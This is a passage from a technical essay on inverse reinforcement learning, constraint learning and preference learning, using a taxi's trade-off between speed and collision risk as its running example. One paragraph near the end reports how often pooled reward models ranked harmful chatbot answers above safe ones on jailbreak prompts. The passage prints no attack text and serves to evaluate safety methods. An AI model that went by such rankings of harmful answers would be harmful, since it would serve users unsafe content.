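A country lane may be missing from the recordings because it is closed, because it is slow, or because nobody lives there. MOCI's likelihood rises at least slightly when the learner forbids any reachable place that the demonstrators missed, so only a threshold on that rise keeps the learner from banning all of them. If the threshold is too high, the learner misses real barriers, and if it is too low, the learner bans places that drivers merely dislike. The MOCI paper takes a range of 0.01 to 2 from earlier work, which is wide enough that the engineer still has to choose the threshold carefully.

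Other methods have this problem too. In grid tests by Liu and colleagues for their benchmark, most of the learned forbidden areas were larger than the true ones, even where the learner's path closely matched the demonstrator's. In the MOCI tests, the share of harmless cells that were forbidden fell with more demonstrations and rose slightly when the same 20 trajectories had to cover a larger grid.

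Baert and colleagues try to remove false bans after training. Their method describes the demonstrated region with a decision tree and turns everything outside it into readable rules, such as "do not be between these two positions and above this height". The method counts how often the learner breaks each rule during training, then deletes the rules that were seldom broken. In an example with three demonstrated paths around an obstacle, this left one of six rules, which blocked a shortcut through the obstacle.

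Deleting these rules made no difference on the task the learner was practising, because it had no reason to break them, but it might have a reason on another task. A car that practised on empty roads would never gain by driving on the pavement, so the rule against it could be deleted before the car encountered a traffic jam, where driving on the pavement could save time. The method also lacks the guarantee that Lindner and colleagues prove. Baert and colleagues describe their safe region as convex because it is a union of rectangles, but such a union need not be convex, since a point between two separate rectangles can lie outside both.

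*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the engineer choose how cautious to be. She sets a confidence level, such as 90 percent, and the method aims to return a constraint at least as strict as the true one with that probability. For following distance, the learned minimum gap should then have a 90 percent chance of being large enough. The method estimates a range for how likely people would be to judge a trajectory safe, and uses a value near the bottom of that range. With few demonstrations, the range is wide and the constraint has to be strict. More demonstrations allow a looser constraint at the same confidence level, so if the car is too slow to be useful, the engineer knows that she needs more data.

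On a simulated walking robot with 150 demonstrations, raising the required confidence that the learned limit is strict enough from 30 to 90 percent led to fewer violations and less reward. On the German motorway tasks, the method at 70 percent confidence had fewer violations and more reward than earlier methods. But 70 percent is a low standard for safety, because it leaves a 30 percent chance that the learned limit is too loose. If it is too loose, every car in a fleet trained on the same data would have the same fault.

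### Drivers who take small risks

CoCoRL requires safe demonstrators, but it is hard to know whether a driver is safe, because any moving car can be in a collision and almost every recorded trip ends without one. A driver who averages one collision per 1,000 trips has a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 trips without any. To be 95 percent confident that her rate is no higher than that, the firm would need to see about 3,000 consecutive trips without a collision. Showing that she crashes no more often than the American rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km would take 2.4 million km, more than most people drive in a lifetime. In practice, an engineer would have to judge drivers by the gaps they leave, their speeds and their hard braking, and assume that these reflect the risk of a collision.

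In their survey, Liu and colleagues distinguish *hard* constraints, which no trip may break, from *soft* ones, which individual trips may exceed as long as the average stays within the limit. The taxi firm's limit is soft, so a learner that treats the clean record as proof of a hard constraint will draw the wrong conclusion. The car could meet a hard limit of zero on the *risk* of a collision only by staying parked. MOCI handles only hard constraints, which suit avoiding a wall or a lake better than keeping a following distance that drivers sometimes let shrink.

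One advantage of a learned soft limit over a hand-written one is that somebody has already driven within it, so it is feasible on the road where the recordings took place. Hand-picked limits can be infeasible. When Liu and colleagues chose the speed limits for their benchmark, they first tried 30 and 35 metres per second, which are closer to speed limits in most countries than their final choice. In many scenarios the car was already going faster than that when the learner took over. They also tried minimum gaps of 40 and 60 metres, but even an agent that knew the rule often drove off the road to keep its distance.

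Demonstrators also break rules. In a robot test from the same benchmark, the researchers put violations into 20, 50 or 80 percent of the demonstrations. The learners broke the true limit more often as that share rose. The maximum-entropy method with one estimated constraint held up best, but it too did much worse at 80 percent. On a road where most people speed, a learner will infer the limit that drivers keep to rather than the posted one. The safe-mixture argument has the same weakness. In Koev's junction, every demonstrator collided on at least a quarter of its trips, so any mixture of them would too.

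### Could an ordinary reward do the same job?

For a single task, IRL has a good chance of matching a constrained demonstrator. The best policy under a limit also maximises

reward − λ × cost

for the right value of λ, even if other policies, like always driving Fast at w = 5, may tie with it. A learner could therefore infer this combined reward directly and ignore the constraint. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Hugessen and others that explored this shortcut. They say that it makes training more stable but makes the learned limit harder to carry over to new situations.

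The airport trip shows why. Suppose one passenger values each minute at $1 and another at $2, and both trips must respect the firm's limit. The best policy for each is then the even mixture of Careful and Fast. For the first passenger, the mixture is among the best policies at a charge of $5,000 per collision, which matches w = 5. At the same charge, the second passenger's trip costs $60 with Careful and $50 with Fast, so the car always drives Fast and exceeds the limit. A charge of $10,000 would make the mixture one of the best policies for the second passenger, but the first passenger's car would then always drive Careful. Lindner and colleagues prove that, in general, a single penalty that works for every demonstrator may not exist, even when the engineer knows all their rewards.

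In their tests, IRL versions with averaged rewards or a shared penalty came closest to safe behaviour when the task stayed the same, but none was reliably safe. At the simulated junction, IRL usually avoided crashes, because a crash also reduced the driver's reward. It broke limits that conflicted with the driver's reward, such as those on speed and distance, and did so more often when the reward changed. The penalty method had more mixed results in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. It never broke the limit on three of the five simulated robots, and on one of those it earned about 90 percent as much reward as the best method. On a fourth robot, it broke the limit every time.

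IRL may therefore be enough for crashes, which the driver has her own reasons to avoid. A constraint is more useful for the gap that a hurried driver keeps against her own interest. Kim and colleagues avoid the two-passenger problem by learning one cost for everyone and setting λ separately for each task. This still requires a limit to determine λ. The algorithm raises λ while the car exceeds the limit and lowers it when the car is below the limit, so the hurried passenger's car ends up with a higher λ without anyone having to calculate it.

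## Can asking people to compare drives reveal the trade-off they want?

Almost no recorded drives end in a collision, so an engineer can learn little from them about how much time a passenger would give up to avoid one. She can instead show people two drives and ask which they prefer. If the drives come from a simulator, they can include a swerve into oncoming traffic or a scrape against a parked car, which nobody would demonstrate on purpose. People can judge these drives without knowing how to drive.

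The engineer also chooses which trips to compare, so she can answer questions that recordings leave open, such as whether drivers who pull out from behind the lorry mind close passes. In a simulator, she can show them two trips that take the same time, only one of which has a close pass. Drivers who mind close passes usually pick the trip without one, and the others have no preference.

### Two questions that set a price

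Most methods interpret the answers with a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If drives A and B have total rewards r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the maximum-entropy formula applied to a choice between two drives, A and B. The odds of choosing A over B are exp(r(A) − r(B)), so only the difference in reward matters. A person chooses at random between drives with equal reward, picks a drive whose reward is higher by 1 about 73 percent of the time, and picks one whose reward is higher by 3 about 95 percent of the time.

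Suppose a passenger prefers a 20-minute trip to an equally safe 30-minute one 88 percent of the time. The difference in reward is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, so each extra minute lowers the reward by 0.2. Suppose she also prefers Careful to Fast 73 percent of the time, a difference of 1. Fast saves ten minutes, which raises its reward by 2, so its two extra collisions per 1,000 trips must lower it by 3, or 1.5 each. Dividing 1.5 by 0.2 gives w = 7.5. With 100 answers to each question, the estimate would be within about 1.3 of the true value 95 percent of the time. A less consistent passenger with the same priorities would give answers closer to 50 percent, but both differences would shrink by the same factor, so w would still be 7.5.

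The second question works only if the passenger knows the collision rates. A video of Fast would nearly always show an ordinary trip that arrived ten minutes early, because 998 trips in 1,000 end without a collision. Viewers who saw only videos would probably choose Fast. The engineer could state the rates in words, though "two in 1,000" may not mean much to someone who has never had to act on such a number. She could also show near-collisions, but then she would need to know how many occur for each real collision.

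It is also uncertain how people judge a short clip. The formula above assumes that they add up the reward within it. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) instead assume, when they learn policies directly, that people judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. For example, one clip might show a car driving faultlessly in a traffic jam, and another a car on an open road that covers twice the distance but brakes late. A viewer who adds up progress may prefer the second clip, while one who judges by regret prefers the first. A learner that assumed the regret-based viewer was comparing totals would wrongly infer that progress hardly matters to her.

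### Sixty hurried passengers and forty careful ones

Pooling answers from different people causes trouble here, as it did with pooled demonstrations. Suppose 60 percent of passengers always prefer Fast to Careful and gain 1 unit from it. The other 40 percent always prefer Careful, because Fast costs them 10 units. The Bradley-Terry model sees odds of 60 to 40 and gives Fast a reward that is higher by ln(1.5), or about 0.41. If the firm switches every trip from Careful to Fast, average welfare changes by

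0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4

The answers would be the same if Fast cost the careful passengers only 0.1 units, and then the switch would raise average welfare by 0.56. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this is a general limit. When people always choose what they prefer, no method can reliably rank options by average welfare from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. (The average also assumes that a unit means the same to every passenger, which comparisons cannot check.)

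Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the learner. In the driving case, it is whether a passenger is hurried or careful. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which greatly harms the few who need them.

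Hidden context is sometimes harmless. If each person's opinion of each drive differs from the average by an independent random amount, with the same distribution for every drive, the fitted ranking normally agrees with average welfare. The airport passengers don't meet this condition because they disagree strongly about one particular drive.

Hesitation can also help by showing how strongly people prefer one drive. Suppose each passenger answers according to the Bradley-Terry model with her own reward. The hurried passengers, for whom Fast is only 1 unit better, then choose it 73 percent of the time, while the careful ones almost never do. Fast wins only 44 percent of the comparisons overall, and the fitted reward is 0.25 higher for Careful. But this works only if people hesitate because their preference is weak, and they may also hesitate because the video is unclear.

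### Adding a drive that nobody wants

With more than two drives, the pooled reward also depends on which drives the engineer includes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited answers about randomly chosen pairs, a fitted Bradley-Terry reward ranks options by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

Suppose the engineer adds Crawl, a trip with no collisions that takes 40 minutes. Hurried passengers rank the drives Fast, Careful, Crawl. Careful passengers rank them Careful, Crawl, Fast. The table shows the share of comparisons that each drive wins.

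| Drives and answers | Fast | Careful | Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Careful only | 60% | 40% | – |
| Crawl added | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Crawl added, hurried passengers claim to prefer it to Careful | 60% | 40% | 50% |

Adding Crawl puts Careful ahead of Fast by about 0.3 in the fitted reward, although nobody ranks Crawl first and nobody has changed their mind about the other two. If the engineer instead added a reckless drive that hurried passengers preferred to Careful and careful passengers ranked last, Fast would win 80 percent of its comparisons and Careful 40 percent. Drives that nobody would perform make comparisons informative about one person, but when comparisons from different groups are pooled, those drives can also determine which group's preferred drive gets the higher reward.

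The last row of the table shows how hurried passengers could exploit this. If they pretend to prefer Crawl to Careful, Fast comes first again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is known to reward this kind of misreporting, so people who understand how a system learns from their answers may have a reason to answer dishonestly.

### Recording disagreement instead of averaging it

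The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is to learn a distribution of rewards for each option instead of a single number. In the simpler version, each option has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ marks an option that people disagree about.

One experiment tested the idea on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone. An option of 0.8 or more was worth twice its number to half the population and nothing to the other half, so its average value was still its own number. Ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count, under which an option worth 0.9 on average ties with one worth 0.4. The new method gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8, which would alert an engineer to look into them.

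The engineer cannot learn from the warning how strongly each side feels. A 60–40 split between Fast and Careful implies only that the difference between their means is about a quarter of the combined spread, and Fast still ranks first. To find out that careful passengers lose 10 units with Fast, she would have to ask them other questions, such as how many extra minutes they would accept to avoid it.

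Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues raise another objection that matters more for a journey than for a single choice. Suppose half the passengers gain 1 from each stretch driven fast and lose 1 from each stretch driven slowly, and the other half feel the opposite. A trip with two fast stretches is worth +2 to one group and −2 to the other, while a trip with one fast and one slow stretch is worth 0 to everyone. But a model that stores a separate distribution for each stretch assigns equal probability to +1 and −1 on every stretch, fast or slow. It can't distinguish the divisive trip from the fair one, because it doesn't record that the same people like every fast stretch.

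### A set of rewards instead of one

To keep track of who likes what, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues learn a whole set of reward functions or policies, each of which should suit one group throughout a trip. They treat every answer as a separate objective. If people answer without error, they prove, the best policy for each group is on the Pareto front of these objectives. Their algorithm looks for such policies without knowing how many groups there are or who belongs to which:

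1. Start with many random candidates.
2. Shuffle the answers. Keep only the candidates that agree with the first answer, then of those only the ones that agree with the second, and so on. If no remaining candidate agrees with an answer, skip it.
3. When one candidate is left or the answers run out, copy a surviving candidate into the next generation. Repeat with new shuffles until that generation is full.
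4. Change the new candidates slightly at random and return to step 2.

A shuffle selects a candidate that drives fast if it happens to begin with hurried passengers' answers, and one that drives carefully if it begins with careful passengers' answers. Errors can break this pattern. The passenger who prefers Careful to Fast 73 percent of the time contradicts her own reward in the other 27 percent of her answers, and any of these could come first in a shuffle.

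None of the tests involved driving, but one on a simulated robot arm posed a similar conflict. One artificial group wanted slow, safe movements, and the other wanted the task done quickly. Over ten random seeds, the new method's best policy for each group tended to score higher than the best from many runs of a standard method, and so did its best compromise between the groups. In a simpler grid test, where the groups disagreed about which of two doors an agent should use, the new method found a policy for each door, while the standard method served only one group.

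The firm would still need to find out which candidate suits a new passenger. In another artificial test, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues chose each group's reward using a further set of answers from that group, which had 2 percent as many answers as the training data. A taxi app could do the same by asking each passenger a few questions.

In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) prove more by making stronger assumptions about people, namely that each answer follows the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward is a weighted sum of d objectives. They show that the number of comparisons needed to find the weights to within an error ε grows in proportion to d/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. They acknowledge that weighted sums leave out lexicographic goals.

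Their main test was a simulated thermostat with three temperatures, three actions and two objectives, saving energy and comfort. The true weights were 0.3 and 0.7, and the method recovered 0.232 and 0.768 on average. These estimates overstate by 42 percent how much energy a unit of comfort is worth. The same percentage error would turn a true w of 4 on the airport trip into 5.7, and the car would drive Careful instead of Fast. In a comparison over ten seeds, the method's error was 0.136, hardly better than the 0.139 of an ordinary fit with one set of weights. Unlike the ordinary fit, the method also produced a range of policies around its estimate.

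This range may not match the range of what people want. In the thermostat test, Cherukuri and Lala produced the range by refitting the weights to random samples of the same answers. If answers from hurried and careful passengers were pooled, nearly every large sample would include both groups, and the fitted weights would all be close to the same compromise. The proof avoids this problem by assuming subsets of the data that cover the extreme weights, but someone would first have to sort the answers by goal. The algorithm also takes the objectives as given and learns only the weights, which is reasonable for minutes and collisions because a simulator can count both.

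### Letting people decline to choose

All these methods make people pick one of the two drives. A passenger who finds Fast better for punctuality but worse for safety may be unable to say which she prefers. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, allow four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Allowing "incomparable" drops Completeness, one of the five axioms that Bowling and colleagues need for a single reward. Drago and colleagues note that it is common to discard such answers as errors. They cite psychological experiments in which people put off choosing more often when the options conflicted more.

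In their model, a drive has a separate reward for each goal. With two goals, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first drive's advantage on each. Every answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score:

- first better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- second better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- equally good: α
- incomparable: γ|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β

The experiment uses α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5. With these values, if the first drive is better by 3 on both speed and safety, a person calls it better 84 percent of the time. If it is better by 3 on speed but worse by 3 on safety, she calls the drives incomparable 64 percent of the time.

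In this model, the odds of "first better" against "second better" are exp(δ₁ + δ₂), the ordinary Bradley-Terry odds for the sum of the goals. An engineer who wanted only the exchange rate between minutes and collisions could therefore get it from the clear choices alone. The other answers help her identify the separate goals.

Even then, she can recover the goals only in part. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two goals and varied enough comparisons, the answers determine both goals except for which is which and how far apart they are. The distance remains unknown because a person who is very sensitive to a mild conflict answers the same way as one who is less sensitive to a sharp conflict. If the learner assumes twice the true sensitivity γ, its "speed" goal will be three parts speed and one part safety. Policies that maximize weighted sums of these blended goals are still on the true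 Pareto front, but they cover less of it. With three or more goals, infinitely many sets of goals fit the answers equally well.

The only experiment used a grid of 25 squares and 5,000 comparisons from a simulated expert in each of ten runs. The trade-off between speed and safety in driving appears in the paper only as a motivating example. With two goals, reaching a target square and reaching the top row, the learner recovered both well. When the researchers added a third goal, keeping away from obstacles, the learner wrongly included some of the obstacle penalty in the other two. The researchers also gave the learner the true value of γ, which nobody would know for a real passenger.

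Chatbots raise the same question, because their developers want answers that are both helpful and harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which people had judged half the pairs of answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. A model trained on both halves without labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for a model trained on helpfulness alone and 4 percent for one trained on harmlessness alone. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Learning a distribution of possible scores for each answer, then using a score near the bottom of it, cut the rate to 13 percent, with accuracy on helpfulness at 66 percent instead of 68. The method of Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues reached 18 percent without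 this cautious scoring and 15 percent with it. These reward models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about chatbots in 2026, but Drago and colleagues still describe conflicting preferences as a limitation of learning a single reward.

Some developers collect separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and a taxi firm could likewise ask which drive felt safer and which felt faster. Each answer would then concern one goal, so the firm would not have to separate the goals afterwards. But a passenger who says that Careful felt safer and Fast felt faster has not said how many minutes she would give up for the extra safety. To learn that, the firm has to make her choose between the two drives and keep her answers separate from other people's.

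## What should the car do when it cannot tell which goal is intended?

A taxi has to choose between Fast and Careful on the airport trip, with no information about its passenger. The firm knows from earlier passengers that one extra collision per 1,000 trips matters as much as 2 minutes of delay to some people and 8 minutes to others. Fast would suit this passenger if the right weight is 2, and Careful if it is 8.

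### Average, worst case or regret

The table gives the cost of each way of driving under both weights, and the results of applying three decision rules to those costs. An option's regret is its extra cost over the best option under the same weight. For example, at weight 2, Moderate costs 28 and Fast, the best option, costs 24, so Moderate's regret is 4.

| Way of driving | Cost at weight 2 | Cost at weight 8 | Average cost | Worst cost | Largest regret |
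|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| Moderate | 28 | 34 | 31 | 34 | 4 |
| Fast | 24 | 36 | 30 | 36 | 6 |
| Coin toss between Careful and Fast | 27 | 33 | 30 | 33 | 3 |

If both weights are equally likely, Careful and Fast tie at an average of 30. A car that minimises its worst-case cost chooses Careful. A car that minimises its largest regret chooses Moderate if it must pick one of the three, and tosses the coin if it may mix them.

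To average the costs, a firm must assign odds to the two weights, and the car's choice depends heavily on those odds. If the weight has a 60 percent chance of being 2, the car always drives Fast. If it has a 60 percent chance of being 8, the car always drives Careful. Because cost rises in proportion to the weight, averaging the costs gives the same result as using the average weight, which is 5 at equal odds. A firm that averages is therefore still using one fixed reward, and it will not choose Moderate at any odds.

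The worst-case rule doesn't need odds, but it ignores them even when the firm has them. On this trip it means planning for the largest weight on the list, even if only one passenger in a thousand has that weight. The rule also depends on any constant added to a passenger's reward, which can't be inferred from behaviour. Suppose a learner had inferred a reward for the weight-2 passengers that added 10 minutes to the cost of every trip, however the car drove. Their choices would be the same, but the costs at weight 2 would be 40, 38 and 34, and the rule would pick Fast.

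Regret doesn't have this problem, because the extra 10 minutes cancel when we compare options under the same weight. But the car's choice then depends on which options are on the list. If the car could also drive recklessly, taking 13 minutes with 4 collisions per 1,000 trips, the penalty for that option would be 21 at weight 2 and 45 at weight 8. The largest regrets would become 9 for Careful, 7 for Moderate, 6 for Fast and 15 for the reckless option. The car would switch from Moderate to Fast because of an option it doesn't choose. An engineer who uses this rule should first remove any option the car isn't allowed to use.

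Both averaging and regret also assume that a minute matters equally to every passenger. That is doubtful here, since the passengers who accept more risk to save time may be the ones who value a minute most. If a minute counts double for the weight-2 passengers, the largest regrets are 12, 8 and 6, and the car drives Fast. Choices alone don't settle how much a minute matters to each passenger, because a stronger preference and a more consistent one have the same effect on choices in the maximum-entropy model.

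The coin toss's regret of 3 is an average. A passenger with weight 2 has a regret of 0 on half her trips and 6 on the others.

### Looking for a policy that is good enough

Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the regret rule to rewards learned from demonstrations. Ordinary IRL trains the car on the reward that best explains the recordings. If the recordings are few or come from a different road, a car trained on that reward may fail at the task. Zhou and Li propose keeping all the rewards that explain the recordings nearly as well and looking for a policy that does well under all of them. They call this method PAGAR (Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward).

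The definition of a *task* here extends the framework of Abel and colleagues. A task consists of an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked, and a set of acceptable policies, each of which ranks at least as high as every unacceptable one. A reward is *task-aligned* if every acceptable policy scores higher under it than every unacceptable one, even if the acceptable policies are in the wrong order.

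For example, suppose the passenger accepts Careful and Moderate but not Fast, ignoring coin tosses. A reward with a weight of 8 is task-aligned because it ranks Fast last, while one with a weight of 2 is misaligned because it ranks Fast first. Any weight above 6 makes the reward task-aligned, so the firm could be far from her true weight and still separate what she accepts from what she doesn't.

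The car cannot identify the aligned rewards directly, so it uses the demonstrations to narrow down the candidates. Zhou and Li first define the candidates by counting how many policies outscore the demonstrator. A car has infinitely many possible policies, so in practice they keep a reward if the best policy under it outscores the demonstrations by no more than a chosen margin.

Suppose half the recorded trips are Careful and half are Fast, so that the recordings average 25 minutes and one collision per 1,000 trips. At weight 5, no policy does better than the recordings. At weight 2, the weighted total is 27 for the recordings and 24 for Fast, and at weight 8 it is 33 for the recordings and 30 for Careful. The difference is 3 in both cases, so with a slack of 3 minutes the list contains every weight from 2 to 8. Each option's regret is largest at one end of this range, so the table above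 gives the answer.

A real car has too many policies and rewards to list, so PAGAR trains three things against each other. The *protagonist* is the policy that the car will finally use. The *antagonist* is a second policy, whose only purpose is to show how well a car could do under the current reward. The third is the reward itself. Training repeats these steps:

1. Record trips driven by both policies.
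2. Train the antagonist to score as high as possible under the current reward.
3. Train the protagonist under the same reward, using the antagonist's trips as well as its own.
4. Change the reward to widen the antagonist's lead over the protagonist, with a penalty if the reward now explains the demonstrations worse than the slack allows.

The antagonist's lead over the protagonist is an estimate of the protagonist's regret. Without the antagonist, step 4 could produce a reward under which every policy scores badly, and the protagonist would learn nothing from it.

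Zhou and Li prove that the resulting policy also maximises a mixture of the candidate rewards, but the proportions of the mixture depend on the policy, so PAGAR doesn't reduce to training on one fixed reward. When the best-fitting reward explains the demonstrations perfectly and the slack is zero, PAGAR gives the same result as a standard form of IRL.

### How much slack?

A small example in the paper's appendix has two possible goals. At a fork, one action always leads to a target. The other leads to a place where the agent may linger, and from there it reaches the target less than 25 percent of the time. The task is to reach the target at least half the time. The reward can give points for being in the lingering place, reaching the target, or a weighted combination of the two. Given the example's demonstrations, maximum-entropy IRL puts all the weight on the lingering place, so the agent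 always takes the second action and fails the task.

PAGAR also fails if the slack is small. As the slack grows, rewards for reaching the target are added to the list, and the agent takes the second action less often. The agent succeeds once it takes that action at most about two-thirds of the time. The best reward scores 2.8 on the scale that measures how well a reward explains the demonstrations, and PAGAR succeeds for any cutoff below 1.1.

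The demonstrations give no reason to set the cutoff at 1.1. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a short list and adjusting it based on how well the trained policy performs. This works in a simulator, where someone can count how often the agent reaches the target. It helps less when nobody is sure what the passenger wants, because nobody can tell whether the policy succeeded.

Too much slack can also stop the car from driving the way all the demonstrators do. Suppose every recorded trip is Careful and the engineer considers weights up to 8. With no slack, the list runs from 5 to 8, Careful has no regret at any weight on it, and the car drives Careful. With a slack of 6 minutes, the list runs from 2 to 8. Under the regret rule, the car then tosses the coin and has one collision per 1,000 trips, even though no demonstrator took any risk.

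### When the method is sure to work

Zhou and Li prove that PAGAR finds an acceptable policy under two conditions. They state these conditions by dividing the acceptable policies into two bands under each task-aligned reward. The upper band lies above a threshold score, and every policy scoring above that threshold ranks higher in the task than every policy scoring below it. The lower band runs from the threshold down to the worst acceptable policy.

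The first condition is that the list contains at least one task-aligned reward, and that the widest upper band among the aligned rewards is narrower than the narrowest lower band. High scores must closely follow the task's ordering of policies, with a wide range of scores below them for policies that are merely acceptable.

The second condition limits the regret of the policy whose behaviour is closest to the demonstrations. That regret must be no larger than the width of the upper band under each aligned reward, and smaller than the width of the narrowest lower band under each misaligned reward. If it is smaller still under every candidate reward, the final policy is sure to land in the upper band.

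Some policy keeps its regret below the width of the narrowest lower band under every reward on the list. The protagonist minimises its largest regret, so its largest regret must also be below that width. But an unacceptable policy scores below both bands under any aligned reward, so its regret there is larger than that width. The protagonist therefore can't be unacceptable.

The airport trip shows why the room matters. The regret rule picks Moderate for the two weights, which satisfies the passenger if she accepts both Careful and Moderate. The two conditions don't fully hold in this case, since neither Careful nor Moderate has low enough regret under both weights, but they are sufficient rather than necessary. If she accepts only Careful, any regret at weight 8 is too much. The rule still picks Moderate, or the coin toss, and neither satisfies her.

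Zhou and Li expect the first condition to hold more easily for tasks that end in success or failure, such as reaching a target without touching an obstacle. They argue that aligned and misaligned rewards differ more in these tasks than in tasks where success is a matter of degree. If they are right, PAGAR should suit "no collisions" better than "as fast as possible".

That is true of a single trip, which either ends in a collision or doesn't. But the method compares policies, whose collision rates can be arbitrarily close to zero. A policy with one collision in a million trips scores only slightly below a policy with none, so a passenger who accepts only a rate of zero allows almost no regret. A limit of one collision per 1,000 trips allows more regret and is still pass-or-fail, but the firm has to choose the limit.

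### Mazes and simulated robots

Zhou and Li first tested PAGAR in two small mazes. In one, the agent has to get through a locked door, and in the other it has to find its way past an obstacle. The objects change position in every episode, the agent sees only a small area in front of it, and it scores nothing unless it reaches the target. They compared PAGAR with GAIL, which trains a policy alongside a classifier trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and with VAIL, a variant that limits how much information the classifier uses. PAGAR can run on top of either.

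With ten demonstrations, the versions with PAGAR learned to solve both mazes with less practice than the versions without it. With one demonstration, the PAGAR version built on VAIL also needed much less practice than VAIL alone.

Another test is closer to driving on a new road. The demonstrations came from the obstacle maze, but the agents had to learn in three other mazes, two with more obstacles and one divided into four rooms. PAGAR did better than GAIL, VAIL and IQ-Learn, the method that Koev built on. This is consistent with the idea behind PAGAR. A reward that fits the old maze best may have picked up details of that maze, and a policy that also does well under the other candidate rewards relies less on those details.

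The gains were smaller on simulated robots that walk, hop or run, where the score is a matter of degree. When the agents could practise, PAGAR reached about the same level as the methods it was added to, but sooner. On the simulated cheetah, it needed half as many rounds as GAIL and VAIL. IQ-Learn did badly on the two-legged walker, but Zhou and Li report that it beat PAGAR and the other methods by a large margin, apparently on the cheetah.

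In another set of tests, the agents learned only from stored data. The table shows average scores over four runs, with the reported variation, for RECOIL, a method designed for that setting, and for a version of it with PAGAR. Higher scores are better.

| Robot | RECOIL | RECOIL with PAGAR |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 106.9 ± 2.7 | 111.2 ± 0.5 |
| Running cheetah | 80.8 ± 17.6 | 92.9 ± 0.1 |
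| Two-legged walker | 108.4 ± 0.0 | 108.4 ± 0.1 |
| Four-legged ant | 113.3 ± 2.8 | 121 ± 5.9 |

RECOIL with PAGAR did no better than RECOIL alone on the walker, and its gain on the cheetah is smaller than the variation in RECOIL's own results. RECOIL doesn't learn a separate reward, so Zhou and Li had to rebuild it to learn one before they could add PAGAR. Some of the difference may come from that rebuild.

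The pattern fits their expectation about pass-or-fail tasks, but it isn't a clean test because the mazes, unlike the robot tasks, also hide most of the surroundings from the agent. This makes learning harder for every method. The results for agents that could practise are mostly learning curves without numerical values. In the conference paper's checklist, Zhou and Li answer a question about error bars by saying that the curves are smoothed.

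The robot tests also provide little evidence about keeping a long list of rewards. For the versions built on GAIL and VAIL, all but one of the listed settings put the cutoff at the best fit, so no reward with a worse fit meets it. Training enforces the cutoff only through a penalty, however. The maze tests used a looser cutoff.

### Two goals in one set of demonstrations

In all these experiments, the demonstrations came from experts at a single task. PAGAR is for a learner that doesn't know which reward fits one task, and it defines a task as having only one set of acceptable policies. A passenger who wants the car to be both safe and fast must therefore combine both requirements into one task, for example at most one collision per 1,000 trips *and* an average trip time of at most 27 minutes.

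Moderate and the coin toss meet both limits, but Careful is too slow and Fast is too dangerous. No weight on minutes and collisions puts Moderate ahead of both Careful and Fast, so a list of weighted sums contains no task-aligned reward, and the guarantee doesn't apply however much slack the engineer allows. She could add other kinds of reward to the list, such as one that penalises a missed flight. The regret rule picks an acceptable policy here only because the weights 2 and 8 are equally far from 5. If the weights ran from 4 to 8, the largest regrets would be 2 for Careful, 4 for Moderate and 6 for Fast, and a car that had to pick one of the three would drive Careful, which is too slow.

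The difficulty is greater when the demonstrators have different tasks. The earlier recordings, half Careful and half Fast, could come from two groups, one that accepts no collisions and one that accepts no trip longer than 22 minutes. PAGAR with a slack of 3 minutes would then choose either Moderate, which neither group accepts, or the coin toss, which gives everyone the wrong drive half the time.

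The engineer might try to combine the two goals into one task by accepting any policy that either group accepts. Careful and Fast are then acceptable, and a weight of 5 is task-aligned because it ranks Moderate last. The regret rule still chooses Moderate. Even if it chose Careful, that would serve only the first group, and the passenger might belong to the second.

A compromise makes more sense when the groups' acceptable sets overlap. If both groups would accept 26 minutes and one collision per 1,000 trips, Moderate would satisfy everyone, although it is nobody's favourite. The regret rule is good at finding such policies, but it doesn't show whether one exists, because the size of the regret doesn't indicate how much regret a passenger will tolerate.

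### Attaching odds to the rewards

Bayesian methods also keep a list of candidate rewards, but they assign a probability to each and update it with evidence. Suppose the new passenger is equally likely to have a weight of 2 or 8, her choices follow the maximum-entropy model, and each extra minute lowers the reward by 0.2. If she picks Fast from the three ways of driving, the probability that her weight is 2 rises to 77 percent, and it rises to 92 percent if she picks Fast again on the next trip.

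*Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses the designer's own reward function as the evidence. The designer writes a reward with particular roads in mind and keeps it if the car drives well there. The method therefore assumes that a reward is more likely to be the one she wrote if it leads to good driving on those roads:

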